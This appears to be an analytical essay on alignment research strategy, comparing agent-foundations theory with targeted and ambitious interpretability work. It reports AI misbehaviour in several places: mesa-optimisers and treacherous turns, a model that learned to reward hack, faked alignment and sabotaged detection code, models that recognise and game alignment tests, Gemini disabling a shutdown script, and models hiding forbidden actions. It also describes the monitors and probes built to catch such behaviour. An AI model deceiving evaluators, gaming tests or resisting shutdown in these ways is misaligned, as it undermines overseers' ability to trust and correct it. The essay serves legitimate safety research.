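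Ngo has also changed his mind about realism, and now holds a view very close to the one he criticised in 2018. The first post of *What just happened* (2026) recounts how alignment research moved away from deep scientific theory. When a commenter wrote that intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, Ngo asked whether people would have thought the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. A subject nobody understands looks messy whether or not a simple theory of it exists. This is a good reason not to rule out a simple theory of intelligence, but little reason to expect one, because famous successes are a biased sample of the subjects people have tried to simplify.

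Ngo quotes a recollection by Rif Saurous that illustrates the opposite danger. Saurous was a graduate student in a learning theory group at MIT from 1997 to 2002. The group believed that limiting a model's capacity was the key to making it generalise, based on intuitions from low-dimensional problems that later proved misleading. It tried to reproduce Yann LeCun's neural network results but could not get the networks to train. It therefore preferred methods that were easier to train and had a better theory, and more or less dismissed neural networks as the way forward. The group had precise mathematics and real data, but its theory still led it away from the systems that people went on to build.

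Ngo criticises Dewey for deferring to the taste of AI researchers who did not yet take the risk from advanced AI seriously. That description may fit some of the outside reviewers, but Dewey gave most weight to Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who he said understood the importance of alignment. He also had separate arguments about AIXI and the alternatives to HRAD. The success of neural networks has made his doubts about applicability look more reasonable, whether or not he was right to defer.

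One commenter who disagreed with Ngo had helped create agent foundations, contributing the main idea behind an early result that Ngo praises as a deep insight. The result shows how programs can cooperate by proving things about each other's code. The commenter saw little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AI systems now in development, and described it as "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy.

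*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) defends the field's distance from current systems. Altair studies agents almost entirely through mathematics and finds it hard to see how an experiment would help. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and he thinks existing models do not display what he wants to understand. He compares his work to the theory of computation, which mathematicians developed before anyone had built a modern computer.

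A critic replied that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, and that many other intuitive ideas have proved hard to formalise. People and current AI models behave like agents in some ways and not in others. If a theory of agency does not apply to either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI systems. Altair answered that he constantly checks his assumptions against reality and will look for ways to apply a theory once he has one. After more than three years he did not have one, and he would not be surprised if it took several more.

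Early work without experiments is reasonable, since there may be nothing to test yet. But a continued lack of experiments matters more now than it did in 2017, because researchers can study capable AI systems directly, and a theory that applies to agents in general should have some consequences for those systems.

Another commenter on Altair's post described one such consequence. The commenter thought of language models as rough versions of Solomonoff induction, and so had predicted that they would be fairly good at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs without extra training. An experiment apparently confirmed this. Other research suggested that training a model on similar data first made it better at predicting ordinary text.

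The commenter called the connection very loose, but it is evidence that people can learn something about neural networks from an idealised theory. Dewey had already written in 2017 that it might be possible to describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that this might not help anyone understand how the network worked or could fail.

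## Four theoretical problems judged by both standards

Dewey doubted that an idealised theory would help anyone see how a real AI system could fail. Four problems from agent foundations can test this doubt, because researchers have worked on each for about a decade or more. The table shows how well the case researchers made for working on each problem meets each standard.

| Problem | What researchers want to know | Strict form of the failure-mode requirement | Loose form | General-understanding argument |
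|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | How can an AI rewrite itself and keep its goals? | Not relevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Logical uncertainty | What odds should a reasoner give to facts it has had no time to calculate? | Not relevant | Not relevant | Relevant |
| Decision theory | How should an agent compare actions when it will take only one of them? | Not relevant | Relevant for one of its stated purposes | Relevant |
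| Mesa-optimisation | When does training produce a system with an objective of its own? | Not relevant until experimenters had a system to study | Relevant | Relevant |

### Self-modification that preserves goals

An AI that can rewrite its own code might make itself more capable but lose the goal its designers gave it. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably reach superintelligence by building a less capable system that improved itself, so the outcome would depend on how well the earlier system reasoned about the later one. The earlier system could not predict what a smarter successor would do in every situation, so it would need some general reason to trust that successor.

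An agent that wanted to be nearly certain might rely on formal proof. Suppose it acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. It would like to conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, because the successor acts only on proofs and whatever this logic proves is true.

Löb's theorem rules out the middle step. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the theorem as follows, where □X means "X is provable":

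□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if a logical system can prove that a proof of P would guarantee P, then it can prove P. Let P be "opening this valve is safe". To trust its successor about the valve, the agent has to prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this can already prove that opening the valve is safe. It can therefore trust its successor only about things it could have proved on its own, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter one. If it assumed that everything provable is true, it could prove any statement, including 0 = 1. MIRI calls this problem the Löbian obstacle.

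The agent could safely trust a successor with a weaker logic, but then each generation would need a weaker logic than the last. It could also trust its future selves without having a reason to, but this leads to what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. For example, an agent might have to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it trusts tomorrow's self to do it, so it never presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant report that existing solutions cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for a good enough outcome.

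Paul Christiano argued in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that a human-level reasoner would handle the problem anyway. Suppose an AI shares our values and can estimate any quantity as well as we can. When it considers building a successor, it can estimate the value of a world that contains the successor equally well. Its estimate will not be predictably too high or too low, so it will take the right amount of care. He concluded that people would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could safely leave it to that AI.

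He also pointed out that people trust their own judgment as far as experience has shown it to be reliable, rather than by axiom. They trust a wise colleague in much the same way, and further evidence can change their minds. An AI that reasoned like this would not need the general rule that Löb's theorem forbids.

Some of the concern about self-modification came from imagining billions of successive changes, each of which would have to be almost perfectly safe. Christiano thought the number was misleading. Once AI does most of the design work, ten improvements of 30% each multiply its efficiency by more than thirteen (1.3¹⁰) and make the earlier work obsolete. Developers could also save up small changes until they added up to 30%. At worst, they would work at 1/1.3 of the possible speed, a loss of less than a quarter.

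The number of changes matters because small risks compound, as in Critch's arithmetic about a million operations. If each change independently had a 1% chance of corrupting the AI's goal, the goal would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten changes but almost no chance of surviving a billion.

One reply was that 30% is a lot to expect from a single software change in machine learning. This makes little difference to the argument, because reaching the same total would take only about 89 improvements of 3%.

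A better reply is that Christiano assumed an AI that reasons as well as people do about everything. An AI might be good enough at mathematics and programming to do most of the work of designing its successors, but still be poor at judging what goals they would have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a competence gap. Christiano accepted that abilities would be uneven. But he thought it would be surprising if an AI understood why its successor would be effective and could not understand why that successor would pursue the right goal, especially with people available to explain.

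Soares and Fallenstein had a different objection to delegation, that nobody can safely hand a task to an AI with incentives to deceive its programmers. This challenges Christiano's assumption that the first AI shares our values, not his reasoning from it. They also agreed that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would reason well about its successors, but they wanted to study that case separately because people make mistakes and this one could be very harmful.

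In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Benya Fallenstein responded to Christiano's argument by moving significantly towards the view that the best plan might begin with an AI about as good as people at mathematical philosophy. The AI would improve itself only tens of times, until it was perhaps 10 or 100 times as capable, and then devise a way of making decisions reliable enough for much faster self-improvement. Fallenstein had at first thought that such an AI would probably be too difficult to create.

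Self-modification meets the loose form of the failure-mode requirement, because anyone can describe an AI that rewrites itself and loses its goal, but it does not meet the strict form. One defender of the research could give toy models that ran into the Löbian obstacle but no realistic AI that did, since nobody knew how to specify a realistic AI. Another defence, made in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, was that a clearly stated difficulty is rare and valuable, even though it was "neither obvious nor certain" that the work would bring anyone closer to a safe AI. Neither standard settles the disagreement with Christiano, who accepted that the failure would be serious but doubted that preventing it would take special research in advance.

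Developers have since built AI systems that improve themselves without proving anything. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier methods favoured the versions that scored best on programming benchmarks, assuming these would also lead to the best later versions. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score and its potential for further improvement do not match. Löb's theorem is no obstacle to these systems, because they select new versions by testing rather than proof. But a benchmark score does not show whether a new version has kept its predecessor's goals, so the original worry still applies.

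### Odds on facts that nobody has calculated

Christiano considered self-modification a special case of reasoning under logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains precisely why ordinary probability theory has trouble with distant digits of pi. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as it does from any other statement. Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything it follows from. A perfect reasoner would then have to be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

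Their solution treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written ℙₙ(φ), is the price at which anyone can buy or sell a share that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves theorems and so settles which shares pay out. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The traders are computer programs that run in polynomial time, which roughly means they are reasonably fast.

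To put this in symbols, suppose a trader buys sᵢ(φ) shares in φ on day i, with a negative number for a sale. Let W be a way of assigning true or false to every statement, with W(φ) = 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. After n days, the trader's profit if W turns out to be right is:

Vₙ(W) = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ Σ_φ sᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − ℙᵢ(φ))

The trader exploits the market if Vₙ(W) is bounded below but not above across all days n and all W still consistent with what deduction has shown by day n. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

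Suppose a reasoner always gives a 20% probability to the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7. A trader could sell it 1,000 shares for $200, each of which pays $1 if a different digit is a 7. About 100 of the claims would be true and cost the trader $100, leaving a profit of $100. The trader could continue forever by spacing out its sales to limit what it had at risk. The reasoner can avoid this only if its prices move towards 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

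Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that many other desirable properties follow from this one criterion. For example, a logical inductor learns to predict patterns among mathematical statements, often long before deduction confirms them, and its beliefs become consistent in the limit. They also found an algorithm that meets the criterion, but called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and does not select what to reason about. Many of its guarantees give a user little idea of how long good beliefs would take.

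As Soares told Dewey, MIRI had no concrete failure in mind when it worked on logical uncertainty, so the work met neither form of the failure-mode requirement. The only case for its relevance is the general-understanding argument.

The result has been useful for the problem of self-trust. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) report that logical inductors come to place strong trust in their own reasoning without the paradoxes that affect an agent relying on proof. MIRI's argument predicts this kind of benefit, since work that targeted no specific failure helped with a problem that involves one. The solution is only partial, because trusting the beliefs that the same algorithm will reach later is much easier than trusting the goals of a redesigned successor.

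ARC's heuristic estimators do a similar job, but ARC developed them by starting from a failure mode. ARC can measure its progress by comparing its estimates with those from random sampling. The logical induction criterion doesn't allow such a comparison, because a reasoner can have poor beliefs for an arbitrarily long time and still satisfy it in the long run.

### Actions that an agent will not take

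Löb's theorem can also cause an agent to err when it only has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own source code and searches for proofs about the outcome of each choice. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so would leave it with more money, and otherwise takes the $10.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's logic can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

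The agent goes wrong without making a logical mistake, because it will take only one action and logic alone doesn't give a sensible answer about what would have happened if it had taken the other. Probability theory has the same difficulty. An action's expected value depends on probabilities that assume the agent takes it, and if the agent is certain that it won't, calculating them means dividing zero by zero.

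Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Soares and Fallenstein describe work by Bárász and colleagues on programs that play this game once and can read each other's source code. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. When it plays a copy of itself, a proof that both cooperate would lead both to cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both programs cooperate.

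These puzzles look remote from AI safety, and supporters give different reasons for studying them. In *Comment on decision theory*, MIRI's Rob Bensinger saw them as signs of gaps in the best current understanding of good reasoning, and wrote that the aim was not to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". Someone who knew no probability theory might build a machine by trial and error that reasons well about probabilities, but would find it hard to predict how a new design would behave.

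Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, listed four purposes for the research:

- learning about the nature of rationality and of philosophy, including whether people can make real progress on such questions
- understanding how an AI might fail because of a flawed decision procedure
- making progress on related puzzles, such as free will and logical uncertainty
- putting human rationality on firmer foundations.

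Dai didn't expect researchers to find the correct decision theory and program it into an AI, or to show that an AI was free of flaws. Any theory people devised might have a weakness that other agents could exploit, so he thought it more important that an AI be able to find and fix such weaknesses itself.

A commenter objected that all of these purposes except the one about AI failures would apply to many other kinds of research. The commenter found much of the discussion of science's replication crisis philosophically unsatisfying, and asked whether writing about that would also count as useful for AI safety. Dai answered that he had not meant to rank decision theory above other subjects, though he found it more tractable than some, such as how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or bad experience. He thought progress was easier to recognize in decision theory because a theory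 has to solve many problems at once, but admitted that the lack of clear progress in recent years might count against this.

The objection is right about relevance, since only one of the four purposes concerns a failure. Soares and Fallenstein give an example of a flaw that this purpose might cover. Two identical AI systems that follow standard causal reasoning would betray each other, even when both know that they will make the same choice. Soares and Fallenstein argued that systems with this kind of flaw could be very capable and act badly even if their goals were good. But Demski and Garrabrant do not justify their own work by such failures. An AI might also correct such a flaw before anyone exploited it, and the flaw could help people contain a dangerous AI.

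Decision theorists have since agreed on some things. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski told two philosophers from Open Philanthropy that nearly everyone who had thought hard about the subject accepted that an agent should choose as though it controls every agent that sufficiently resembles it. One of the philosophers, Nick Beckstead, asked how much resemblance was enough, and how he could estimate how many extra votes his own vote brings a presidential candidate. Demski said that it depended on how closely other people's decisions correlated with Beckstead's. People still disagreed about how to reason about actions not taken, and about whether an agent should sometimes disregard what it has observed. The debate continued in July 2026, when one writer proposed recasting the subject as a theory of commitment and another urged people to stop doing decision theory without metaphysics.

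### A learned system with its own objective

Mesa-optimisation is the clearest case of a failure that people named through theory. It is close to the danger Taylor described, in which a search such as gradient descent finds a program that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Demski and Garrabrant call the original search the base optimiser and the program it finds a mesa-optimiser.

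The base optimiser and the mesa-optimiser can have different objectives, since the mesa-optimiser's objective only has to produce good results in training. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, the base optimiser's objective is pizza and the mesa-optimiser's is kneading dough. As long as kneading leads to pizza, nobody can tell the difference. In new circumstances, the system might knead dough and never bake it.

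The danger is greater if the learned system understands that it is in training. It could then perform well to avoid being changed, and pursue its own objective once training ended. Bostrom had already called this kind of behaviour a treacherous turn.

Demski and Garrabrant use a simple case to show why tests alone cannot rule this out. Suppose a program should always print 1, a single 0 would be catastrophic, and nobody can understand the code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest such delay among programs of a given length is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. So no computable rule can determine from a program's length how long to test it before trusting it completely. This result concerns the worst case and does not show how often training produces such programs.

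People who worked on foundations deserve much of the credit for naming the failure. Demski and Garrabrant trace it to a 2015 note on "optimization daemons" by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a detailed account that Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three colleagues published in 2019. In *Embedded Agency*, the problem arises from the general question of how an agent made of parts can keep those parts from working against each other.

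However, the theorists already had a real example to work from. Evolution selects organisms for reproduction, but it has produced people who want many other things and sometimes choose not to have children. The theorists were also asking how a search could go wrong, which is closer to Christiano's failure stories than to curiosity about agency.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a relevant experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it appears to have succeeded. They then trained the model on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible.

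The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned, although they had not trained it to do any of this. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear.

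This is strong evidence that training can produce a model that seems safe in familiar tests and acts badly elsewhere. MacDiarmid and his colleagues did not train the model to sabotage anything, though they made it easier for the model to discover ways to cheat. The experiment doesn't show that the model has a stable objective and searches for ways to achieve it, which is what the theory of mesa-optimisation describes. The theory also did not lead anyone to predict that giving the model permission to cheat would prevent most of the harm. But it probably influenced what the researchers looked for, since Hubinger was one of them.

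### Failures that experimenters found first

Mesa-optimisation suggests an argument against the failure-mode requirement. If researchers find failure modes through theory, a funder who asks for one at the outset may turn away the work that would discover them. The strict form of the requirement would have excluded mesa-optimisation in 2015, when nobody could point to a system that had the problem. The loose form would have excluded much less, because most of the work came after Yudkowsky had described how a search could produce an optimiser with the wrong objective, which gave researchers a class of failures to study.

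Experimenters have also found failures they were not looking for. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the search would not have found this trick in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. A theorist who began by listing those features would probably have missed it too.

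If Bird and Layzell had needed to name a safety failure in advance, they could not have justified their experiment either. So the argument supports exploratory research of any kind and gives no special reason to prefer theory. The experiment at Anthropic, however, easily met the requirement, because cheating in training was already a well-known failure, and it still uncovered something its researchers had not expected.

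Theory has a clearer advantage with failures that tests may not reveal in time. If an AI would behave well until people could no longer correct it, researchers who waited to observe the failure would see it only when it caused harm. This was a good reason to think about mesa-optimisation before anyone could study it in a laboratory. It is a weaker reason to rely on theory alone now that experimenters can produce models that behave well in one setting and attempt sabotage in another.

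It is also unclear whether funders could have picked out mesa-optimisation in advance. A funder who allowed for such discoveries by relaxing the requirement to target a specific failure mode would also have paid for logical induction, which produced impressive mathematics and some insight into self-trust but did not identify a comparable failure that developers could test for.

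## The same dispute in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether their work needs to target a specific failure mode, much as agent foundations researchers do. But interpretability researchers study networks that already exist, so they can test some of their arguments by experiment.

The ambitious aim in interpretability research is a full account of how a network works. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Elhage and colleagues compared this to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. They hoped it would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built. They did not tie the work to one failure, so their argument is a version of the general-understanding argument.

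The aim of targeted research is to build a tool that helps with a stated safety task, such as finding out whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Such a tool can succeed even if most of the network is still not understood.

In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability research was close to the ambitious end. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described it as building a foundation and concentrating on superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. For example, a well-known neuron in one image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons were like that, researchers would learn very little from reading them one at a time.

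Sparse autoencoders were the main attempt to get around this. A network's activation at a given point is a long list of numbers, *h*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Nearly all the *f* values are zero for any one activation. If the method works, each direction stands for a single concept, and researchers can see which concepts are active without deciding in advance what to look for.

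### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and would work on problems where it could measure a benefit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) attributes the change mainly to disappointing progress in ambitious work and to newer models having begun to do things worth investigating, such as cheating on tasks and recognising tests.

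The team had judged its autoencoders by how accurately they could rebuild activations from a limited number of directions. Some new designs improved this score, but nobody knew what score an autoencoder needed to be useful. The team learned far more when it used autoencoders for a task and compared them with simpler tools.

The most important comparison was with probes. Researchers build a probe by collecting labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and recording the model's activation, *h*, for each. They then fit weights, *w*, so that the score *w* · *h* is high for dishonest answers and low for honest ones. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation, while a sparse autoencoder probe can use only a few of the *f* values.

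The team predicted that the autoencoder probe would work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of data. Suppose the dishonest answers in the training set are all long. An ordinary probe might partly measure length and then miss short lies. A probe limited to a few readable concepts has fewer ways to make this mistake, and a researcher who found "long answer" among the concepts could remove it. Researchers test the prediction by fitting both probes to the same examples and comparing them on examples of a different kind. Nanda and his colleagues report that the prediction "by and large seems to have been false". Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, or making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

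These results count against one expected use of autoencoders. Researchers can only probe for something they already suspect, because they have to label examples of it. Autoencoders, by contrast, had helped people discover things they were not looking for, including signals inside a model that mark whether it can recall facts about a person or place. The team still thought autoencoders were useful for such discovery, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. This judgment about priorities leaves open whether the dictionary entries correspond to real concepts.

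The team's leading example of targeted work came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a pair of prompts that differed in whether the situation looked like a test. The difference gave them a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat the steering vector, although researchers had developed them partly to find cleaner directions.

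The 8% is stronger evidence that the original 0% was wrong than that the true rate is 8%. Subtracting a vector can have side effects. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario, so the researchers could not assume that it had also stopped noticing tests.

### What the team asks of a project

Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models. Success on the task should be something that would convince the researchers they were closer to a goal that matters for advanced AI. Nanda and colleagues warn that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, would do very well on a badly chosen benchmark but miss strategic deception.

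This resembles the failure-mode requirement but is more permissive in one respect. The team lets researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, as long as they look for a proxy task at the end. The task can be a prediction with no obvious connection to safety. In one project, researchers compared a model trained to reason with the base model it came from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at telling when to. They let the base model write, used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, and recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

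That project doesn't examine any failure. The team requires evidence that an insight is real, and relies on its choice of subject to link the work to harm.

The team also accepts that some problems don't need interpretability. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and saw that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they made clear in the prompt that allowing shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied. A project committed to explaining the network's internals would have taken much longer to reach the same answer.

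### The case for understanding the whole network

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim the same month in a personal post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Gao compares targeted methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message provides a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer look directly at what the program is doing, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks looking directly matters most when outward behaviour is not enough to answer the question, such as whether a model is scheming.

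Gao also argues that advanced AI will probably look very different from current models. Developers who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes would break it. Otherwise, they may not learn that it has stopped working until something goes wrong.

The strongest evidence in the post is the progress made since 2022. That year, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model by finding the circuit responsible, meaning the parts of the network that carry it out. The circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left much of the network's machinery unexplained. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check such a circuit, they replace everything outside it with average values and see whether the behaviour remains.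 The comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because the team trained new models that were easier to interpret, whereas the 2022 researchers explained an existing model.

Gao and Nanda's DeepMind team agree that research needs feedback from experiments, but they disagree about what the experiments should measure. Nanda's team wants to judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, while Gao wants to judge it by how completely it explains a network's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders illustrate a risk in Gao's approach, because a technical score improved without showing that the method was useful. Gao's tests are harder to pass by accident, and every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest ones. But even a perfect score would not show that the explanation helped anyone make a model safer.

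A commenter on the post thought full understanding was unattainable. Nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Weaker arguments also face practical problems. For instance, when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the disabled part look unimportant. ARC faces a similar difficulty with its plan to explain everything that happens inside a network. The commenter still wanted ambitious work to continue, partly because much of it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

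Nanda is more pessimistic. The podcast host Robert Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". In their own post, Nanda and his colleagues called such work one bet among several and did not say it should stop.

Another commenter made probably the best argument for the ambitious aim. Developers who use a tool to decide which models to keep, or how to train them, will favour models whose bad behaviour the tool does not detect. Every targeted tool may therefore become less useful the more developers rely on it. If developers understood what caused the behaviour, they could correct it at the source. The argument is about a mechanism by which safety tools fail, so it would satisfy the loose form of the failure-mode requirement. Nobody has fully understood a large model, so nobody can yet test whether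 full understanding would be less vulnerable to this problem.

### A challenge to the reason for sparse autoencoders

The case for sparse autoencoders depended on networks being tangled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the evidence for this. Cammarata had helped find some of that evidence in the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata attributes this to weak tools and faults in the model's architecture. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

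Cammarata reports a similar change for language models. An automated project in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weight to give a neuron's weak responses, but the gap between 1.7% and 90% is too wide for those choices to explain fully.

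If Cammarata is right, a large foundational effort tried to solve a problem that mostly did not exist. Proxy tasks showed earlier that autoencoders were disappointing detectors, but they did not show why, or that researchers might do better by going back to the neurons. The suggestion to go back came from people who studied the networks directly, with no particular failure in mind.

The suggestion soon led to a test on safety tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) replaced probes and steering vectors with single neurons, which need no further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as DeepMind's team would have expected. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours that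 researchers had hidden in a model. They also helped show that most of the unlearning methods in the study appeared to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team had mainly been pursuing a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has turned to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It has kept some basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training.

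Researchers had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but the need for partial explanations had grown. Anthropic's models and others had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". Claude Mythos 5.2 was also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This weakens the simple method that had worked for DeepMind's team in the shutdown experiment, because written reasoning is a poor guide to a model that leaves much of its thinking unwritten.

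Meanwhile, translating activations into text turned out to be tractable, and Anthropic has built monitors based on this approach and runs them in production. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Two leading teams now put targeted work first, which is meaningful evidence about priorities. The evidence is weaker because the teams did not reach their views independently: DeepMind's team based part of its case on Lindsey's steering experiment. An 18-month horizon also favours research that produces results quickly, however valuable slower work might eventually be. Neither team concluded that having a full account of a network would be useless.

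### Where a targeted tool came from

If targeted tools depend on earlier work that had no target, a field that funds only targeted work may eventually run out of ideas for new tools. One way to check is to trace a tool back to its sources. Anthropic's best-documented tool for turning activations into text is the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used it in audits of new Claude models.

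The tool consists of two language models, each starting as a copy of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Nobody can look up what an activation really means, so, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, the researchers count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. They train both models to reduce the average squared error:

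error = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Here *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the activation recovered from it. Always guessing the average activation scores 0 on the researchers' scale, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The two models scored about 0.3–0.4 after initial training on text summaries, and 0.6–0.8 after full training.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Well before the model replied, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. In a separate test, AI agents with the tool were better than those using other methods at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved.

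The descriptions also make many false claims about the text the model is reading. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* concludes that the tool fails for both understanding and controlling models, because the verbaliser can invent the thoughts people want to monitor. That conclusion is too harsh where researchers can check a lead, as they did with the training data. But invented thoughts are a serious problem when the question is what a model intends, because nobody can observe that directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could only check whether the tool's readings changed as expected. For example, it flagged suspicion of being tested more often in real tests than in ordinary use, where it flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing tests.

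Several earlier methods resemble parts of the tool. *LatentQA*, for instance, trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations.

| Earlier method | What it provides | What the new tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The words an activation points towards | Whole descriptions instead of single words |
| Sparse autoencoders | A few active concepts from a learned dictionary | Descriptions that are not limited to a fixed dictionary |
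| *LatentQA* and activation oracles | Answers in plain language about an activation | Training that does not need examples with known answers |
| HyperSteer | A steering vector made from written instructions | A way to get from activations to text as well |

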